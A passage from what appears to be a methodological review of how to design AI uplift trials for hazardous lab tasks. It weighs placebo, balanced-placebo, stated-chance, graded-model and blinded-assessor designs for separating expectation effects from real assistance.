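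People who had answered the brain-training flyer improved on intelligence tests by the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points, while the others did not improve. An hour of training is very unlikely to raise intelligence that much, so the gain probably came from motivation or expectation. But people had chosen which flyer to answer, and those drawn to brain training may have been more willing to work hard on the second test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that something other than the treatment can change objective scores, but weaker evidence that expectation caused the gain. It also supports Boot and colleagues' warning that giving both groups an activity does not make their expectations equal.

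A farming experiment in Tanzania is closer to an uplift trial because the farmers worked for a whole season and had to make many decisions. For *Behavioral Responses and the Impact of New Agricultural Technologies* (2014), Bulte, Beekman and colleagues gave farmers either a modern or a traditional variety of cowpea seed. Farmers in an open trial knew which variety they had, while in a parallel double-blind trial neither the farmers nor the staff who dealt with them knew.

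The modern seed produced a larger harvest than the traditional seed in the open trial but not in the double-blind one. Farmers who knew they had modern seed harvested about as much as farmers who did not know which seed they had, but those who knew they had traditional seed harvested much less. The apparent benefit of the modern seed therefore came entirely from the control group doing worse, probably because farmers expected little from the traditional seed and put less work into it or planted it on poorer land.

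If an internet-only arm reacted in the same way, an AI assistant could appear useful without contributing anything. Standard measures of the farmers' work and land also missed most of the change in their behavior. People can work differently without reporting less effort, so the similar effort ratings in Active Site's trial are only partly reassuring.

The reaction may well be smaller in a laboratory. A farmer with disappointing seed can sensibly spend the time on another crop, whereas Active Site's participants had to spend their paid hours in the laboratory. But they could choose which task to work on, so someone who thought assembling DNA was hopeless without AI could have spent those hours growing cells. Effort ratings would not have revealed this.

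### Long, difficult tasks

No published experiment appears to have varied people's beliefs about a current AI assistant and then measured their success on a long technical task, so the effect of those beliefs has to be judged from how such tasks work.

Persistence matters most when each attempt has a real chance of success. Suppose a novice has a 10 percent chance of completing a step on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success after n tries is:

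1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each try has an independent 10 percent chance of success, making seven tries instead of five raises the chance of succeeding at least once from 41 to 52 percent. Confidence in an assistant could produce that gain without any useful advice if it led people to make two more attempts. An expectancy effect too small to notice on a timed puzzle could become important over eight weeks.

However, if a participant's plan cannot work, more attempts do not help. In the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, just over half of the AI users who had requested materials for the DNA task ended the task with such a plan. More confidence would have helped them only if it had led them to find the mistake. Expecting help from AI should therefore matter more for growing cells, where practice and patience help, than for choosing DNA fragments, where a person needs the right knowledge.

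Participants' expectations can also fade. Active Site's AI users lost some of their confidence, and participants in Kosch and colleagues' study rated their performance after the puzzles lower than they had expected beforehand. Over a long trial, internet-only participants' growing belief that they are missing out may bias the results more than AI users' initial excitement. A placebo would address both for as long as participants could not tell the assistants apart.

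On short tasks with objective scores, expecting help from an AI probably changes average performance by a few percentage points at most. If a trial measures a very large effect, a placebo arm would therefore be useful mainly for learning about general assistance. Expectation matters more when the measured effect is small, when people can choose how often to try, or when the outcome is a rating of how useful the AI was.

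Small expectancy effects are also very hard to measure directly. If expecting help raised the success rate at growing cells from 55 to 60 percent, researchers would need about 1,530 people per arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, roughly 20 times as many as Active Site had.

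## Measuring expectations without a placebo assistant

A fourth position in this debate is to accept that participants will know which tool they have, or will soon work it out. Researchers can then measure what participants believe about the tool, or change those beliefs on purpose and see whether the results change too. These designs don't need a perfect placebo, although some still need a second assistant and one requires lying to participants.

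### Separating the description from the tool

In a balanced placebo design, half of the participants get the real treatment and half get a placebo. Researchers then tell half of each group that they have the treatment and the other half that they have the placebo. Enck, Klosterhalfen and Zipfel describe its traditional use with everyday drugs such as alcohol, caffeine and nicotine in *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* (2011). An AI trial would have these four groups:

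| | Gets the full assistant | Gets only the internet |
|---|---|---|
| **Hears "you have AI"** | Ordinary AI arm | Sham AI |
| **Hears "you have no AI"** | Hidden AI | Ordinary internet-only arm |

Comparing the hidden-AI arm with the internet-only arm measures the effect of the AI's help on people who don't expect it, while comparing the sham-AI arm with the internet-only arm measures the effect of believing that one has AI help, without the help itself. Both comparisons assume that participants believe what they are told.

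Hidden AI is the hardest of the four to make credible, because researchers would have to pass off the assistant's answers as something else. If they presented the answers as messages from a human expert, participants would expect at least as much help as from an AI. Sham AI is believable when the AI supposedly works in the background, as in the word-puzzle experiments, but researchers can't fake eight weeks of useful conversation.

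Alcohol researchers have also found it much harder to persuade people who have drunk vodka that they haven't than to persuade people who haven't that they have. Colloff and Flowe (2016), in *The effects of acute alcohol intoxication*, made plain tonic water pass for vodka and tonic by adding vodka-soaked limes and wiping vodka around the rims of the cups. Lyvers and Maltzman (1991), in *The balanced placebo design*, gave some of their 80 participants alcohol and told them it was only a mixer, but the participants' ratings of the drink showed that the alcohol had overridden the instructions. They concluded that the design cannot separate the effects of alcohol from the effects of expecting it when the dose is large enough to change behavior. An assistant that gives expert answers would be comparable to a large dose.

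In a milder version, researchers tell everyone that they have an AI and vary only how good people think it is. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, did this with three GPT models and three Claude models. Each of 162 online workers used one model, after reading a page that described either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same company. They used the model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. The best entry for each task won $10.

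The descriptions changed people's opinions of the model. Before using it, participants who had read an exaggerated description rated its intelligence at 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.8 for those who had read an understated one. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but did not close. The quality of the finished work improved with the model's actual capability but did not vary with the description.

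This is the most direct evidence so far that beliefs about a modern assistant have little effect on what people produce with it. But the tasks were short and easy to attempt, so persistence could have had little effect on the results. With 54 people per description group, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

Participants also had to pass a short quiz on the description before they started. The quiz matters because people may ignore what they read, as some apparently did in Kloft and colleagues' experiment. Enck and colleagues add that skeptical participants may wonder why researchers are telling them which group they are in, so the study needs a believable cover story.

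Two of the four groups hear something false. Researchers can soften this with "authorized deception", in which people agree beforehand that some of what they hear may be untrue. According to Enck and colleagues, the warning did not spoil the data in an experiment on pain, but people doing a long technical task would have more time to act on their suspicions.

### When the parts do not add up

A balanced placebo trial can also test whether the effects of treatment and belief simply add together, as ordinary placebo trials assume. Hammami, Hammami and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation*. They gave 480 healthy volunteers either a placebo or hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that makes people drowsy, and varied what they said about the capsules.

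Participants rated their drowsiness for seven hours, and the researchers combined its strength and duration into one score. The drug raised the score by 58 points in people who thought they had taken a placebo. Among people who had taken a placebo, believing it was the drug raised the score by 41 points. These two effects add up to 99 points, but people who knew they had taken the drug scored 140 points higher than people who knew they had taken the placebo.

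The extra 41 points are an interaction, meaning the drug had a larger effect on people who believed they had taken it. For example, someone who feels slightly sleepy and expects to be drowsy may stop resisting sleep. The deception seems to have worked. The researchers later questioned 129 of the deceived participants, and 118 said they had believed the description when they took the capsule. But the researchers reached only a little over half of all participants, and drowsiness ratings are easier to influence than a count of living cells.

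A user's confidence and an AI assistant's knowledge could plausibly interact in a similar way. A confident user would ask more questions, but these would help only if the assistant knew the answers, and its knowledge would help little if the user didn't ask for it.

### Varying the stated chance of the better assistant

Researchers can change participants' beliefs without lying by giving them different chances of getting the better assistant and telling each person their chance. The economics paper *Selective Trials* (Chassang, Padro i Miquel and Snowberg, 2010; final version 2012) developed the theory. *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) turned it into a simpler "two-by-two blind trial".

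First, researchers randomly divide participants into a low-chance group and a high-chance group. They tell each group its true chance, say 20 or 80 percent, of getting the full assistant. They then assign the full assistant or the control assistant within each group at those rates, without telling anyone which one they got. The result for each participant is:

Y = baseline + τ × T + b × B + τ × b × I + chance variation

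Here, τ is 1 for the full assistant and 0 for the control assistant, and b measures how much belief has changed the person's behavior, from 0 to 1. T is the effect of the treatment alone, B is the effect of the changed behavior alone, and I is their interaction.

Suppose the low chance leaves behavior unchanged (b = 0) and the high chance changes it completely (b = 1), with these invented success rates:

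| Stated chance of the full assistant | Control assistant | Full assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 20% |
| 80% | 18% | 30% |

The three effects are:

T = 20 − 14 = 6 points

B = 18 − 14 = 4 points

I = (30 − 18) − (20 − 14) = 6 points

The treatment and the behavior separately add a total of only 10 points, but together they raise success from 14 to 30 percent, a gain of 16 points. The other 6 points appear only when a confident person has the full assistant, so neither belief nor the assistant alone accounts for them.

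This means that an ordinary placebo trial could underestimate what the hazardous capability adds in real use, even if it is perfectly blinded. If participants have an even chance of each assistant and their behavior changes half as much as it would if they were confident of having the full one (b = 0.5), 16 percent succeed with the control assistant and 25 percent with the full one. The specific effect is 9 points, as in the invented three-arm trial. It would be 12 points among people confident of having the full assistant, as a real attacker would be.

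The interaction can also be negative. *Selective Trials* gives the example of patients who eat more fat because they are taking a drug for high cholesterol, which hides some of the drug's benefit. Similarly, people who are sure they have an expert assistant may stop checking its answers.

Nobody had run a two-by-two blind trial when Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues wrote, so they compared six existing antidepressant trials in which patients had different chances of getting the drug. Patients with a 65 to 70 percent chance were much less likely to drop out than those with a 50 percent chance. Paroxetine's benefit over placebo was 3.4 points larger on a depression scale when the chance was higher. Imipramine's benefit over placebo was about the same at either chance, but patients with the higher chance improved about 5 points more, even on placebo.

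These differences may have other causes, because researchers did not randomly assign the chances. Only one of the paroxetine trials used even odds, and its patients had a milder form of depression than those in the other two. The interaction shrank only slightly when the researchers adjusted for severity, but six trials are too few to rule out other differences. Chassang and colleagues call the results only suggestive.

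The design has two serious drawbacks in an uplift trial. Participants must be unable to tell the assistants apart, since a stated chance of 20 percent won't shape the expectations of someone who has recognized the full assistant. The design also needs a very large sample. Because the stated chances must be true, only a fifth of the low-chance group gets the full assistant and only a fifth of the high-chance group gets the control. Detecting the 6-point interaction with 80 percent power would take about 8,500 people.

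### Openly labeled assistants of graded capability

A trial could instead give each arm a different assistant, from an old model to the newest, and tell participants truthfully which one they have. Before starting, participants would estimate how likely they were to complete each step with it. Researchers would then check whether success across the arms followed the models' measured hazardous knowledge or the participants' expectations.

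Suppose people using three successive models rate the help they expect at 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and 14, 15 and 25 percent of them succeed. Expectations rose evenly, but success jumped only with the third model. If hazardous knowledge also jumped with the third model, it explains the results better than expectation does, unless expectation matters only once it is very strong. But if the third model was also better at planning, that could explain the jump too. The comparison is most useful when models differ in hazardous knowledge but have similar general ability and reputations, and such models are rare.

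Economists have already run trials with many models. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) studied translation and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a 12.3 percent reduction in working time and a 0.25-point rise in grades on a seven-point scale. A later trial, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), gave workers in consulting, data analysis and management either no AI or one of thirteen models. The models' own work improved steadily with computing power, but the quality of what people produced with them stayed flat.

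The researchers attribute this to people settling for work that is good enough. If so, similar results across the arms of an uplift trial would not rule out that the newer models are more dangerous, because an attacker might not settle so easily.

Survey answers about expected help are easy to collect but may be careless. *Selective Trials* describes a method that gives participants a financial reason to answer carefully. Each participant names the most they would pay for the treatment, and the researchers then draw a random price. Anyone who named at least that price pays it and gets the treatment, while everyone else joins the control group. Participants do best by naming their true value, because their bid affects only whether they buy, and the random draw sets the price.

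In an uplift trial, people could bid part of their participation fee for the full assistant. Researchers would assign it at random among people who made the same bid, and could see whether it helped enthusiasts more than doubters. But a high bid may mean someone expects the assistant to save them work rather than make them more successful. Someone who bids high and loses may also be especially tempted to use a chatbot at home.

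### Chat logs and effort

Researchers can also look for expectancy effects in what participants do. Chat logs show how many questions people ask and whether they challenge the answers, and laboratory records show how long they work and how often they try again. These behaviors may be mediators, meaning that the assistant changes them and they in turn change the result. In a mediation analysis, researchers try to divide the assistant's total effect into a part that passes through a mediator, such as hours worked, and a part that does not.

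This can go wrong even in a perfectly randomized trial, because participants still choose how hard they work. Suppose each arm has 100 people, half of them determined. With only the internet, 40 percent of the determined people and 10 percent of the others succeed. The assistant raises both rates by 10 percentage points, and working longer makes no difference. All the determined people work long hours in both arms. Half of the others also work long hours if they have the assistant, because they enjoy using it.

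| Arm | Long hours | Short hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-only | 20 of 50 succeed (40%) | 5 of 50 succeed (10%) | 25% |
| Full assistant | 30 of 75 succeed (40%) | 5 of 25 succeed (20%) | 35% |

The total effect of 10 points is correct. But an analyst who compares people with the same hours finds no effect among those who worked long hours and a 10-point effect among the rest. With a standard mediation analysis, the analyst would attribute 5 of the 10 points to longer hours, even though longer hours did nothing. The mistake arises because the long-hours group contains only determined people in one arm and a mixture in the other. Researchers could correct it if they had measured determination, but they can never be sure they have measured every such trait.

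Participants' progress can also affect how long they work and how much they use the assistant. Someone whose cells are growing may work longer, while someone whose cells keep dying may send the assistant more questions. The latter could be why heavier AI users in Active Site's trial were no more likely to grow cells.

Such behavior can be ambiguous, as it is in Morabito and colleagues' logs. On the acronym task, participants given exaggerated descriptions of their model sent more and shorter messages than those given understated ones, and their submissions were about twice as close to the model's wording. High expectations might have made them more demanding and less inclined to contribute ideas. But two-thirds of them were using the weakest model in its family, while two-thirds of the people given understated descriptions were using the strongest. Some of the extra messages may have been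 attempts to get a decent answer from a weaker model.

A better way to study effort is to vary it at random. *Selective Trials* proposes this for cases where no suitable placebo exists. Researchers could pay some participants a flat fee and others a large bonus for success, then randomly assign the full assistant or the internet within each payment group. If the bonus made people work harder and the assistant helped both groups equally, differences in effort would probably not explain the assistant's effect. Researchers wouldn't need to mislead anyone, but money may change effort differently than belief in the assistant does. For example, a bonus might make someone work longer without making them trust the assistant enough to try a difficult procedure.

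Logs are worth keeping even when they cannot establish a cause. They can show that one arm barely used its assistant, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that repeating a study of a closed model depends on logs, prompts and records of the settings.

### Blinded assessors

The easiest measure is to keep the people who judge the results from knowing which arm each participant was in. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions*, which discusses treatments for chronic pain, gives examples such as filming patients as they walk and having trained raters score the videos later. In an uplift trial, independent experts could similarly score photographs of cell cultures or videos of laboratory technique, as long as no chat window was visible.

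Morabito and colleagues' results suggest that it is important to score participants' work independently. How a model was described affected participants' ratings of it, but not the quality scores that GPT-5 gave their work using a fixed rubric. A trial that relied on participants' opinions of the assistant would have measured the effects of the description as well as those of the model.

Blinded assessors cannot correct for how participants' beliefs affect their work, so the practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered blinding assessors only a partial solution.

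Researchers can at least withhold the hypothesis from participants. They could truthfully say that they are studying how people solve laboratory problems, without adding that they expect the AI arm to do better. This may reduce participants' attempts to please the researchers, but people who find every chatbot blocked on their computer will probably guess what the trial is about.

### Comparison with a control assistant

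Most of these designs are for studying belief, whereas a control assistant is meant to isolate the hazardous capability. Only graded arms test that capability directly without a purpose-built control, and they do so less precisely than a control assistant would. Researchers can add blinded assessors and chat logs to any of the other designs with little extra work.

| Design | Question answered | Need for deception | Main weakness |
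|---|---|---|---|
| Control assistant | How much does the hazardous capability add to general assistance? | None if people agree not to know which assistant they have | People may notice the missing knowledge |
| Balanced placebo design | How much comes from the assistant, from belief and from their interaction? | Yes, in two of the four groups | People may not believe the description once they use the tool |
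| Varying the stated chance | Does the assistant help more when people are confident that they have it? | None if the stated chances are true | It needs thousands of people and assistants they cannot tell apart |
| Graded, openly labeled assistants | Do results follow the models' capability or people's expectations? | None | General ability, hazardous knowledge and reputation usually rise together |
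| Chat logs and effort | How do people work differently with the assistant? | None | People choose their own effort, so its effects are hard to separate from their other traits |
| Blinded assessors | Is the work better when the judge does not know the arm? | None | It cannot correct for changes in how hard participants try |
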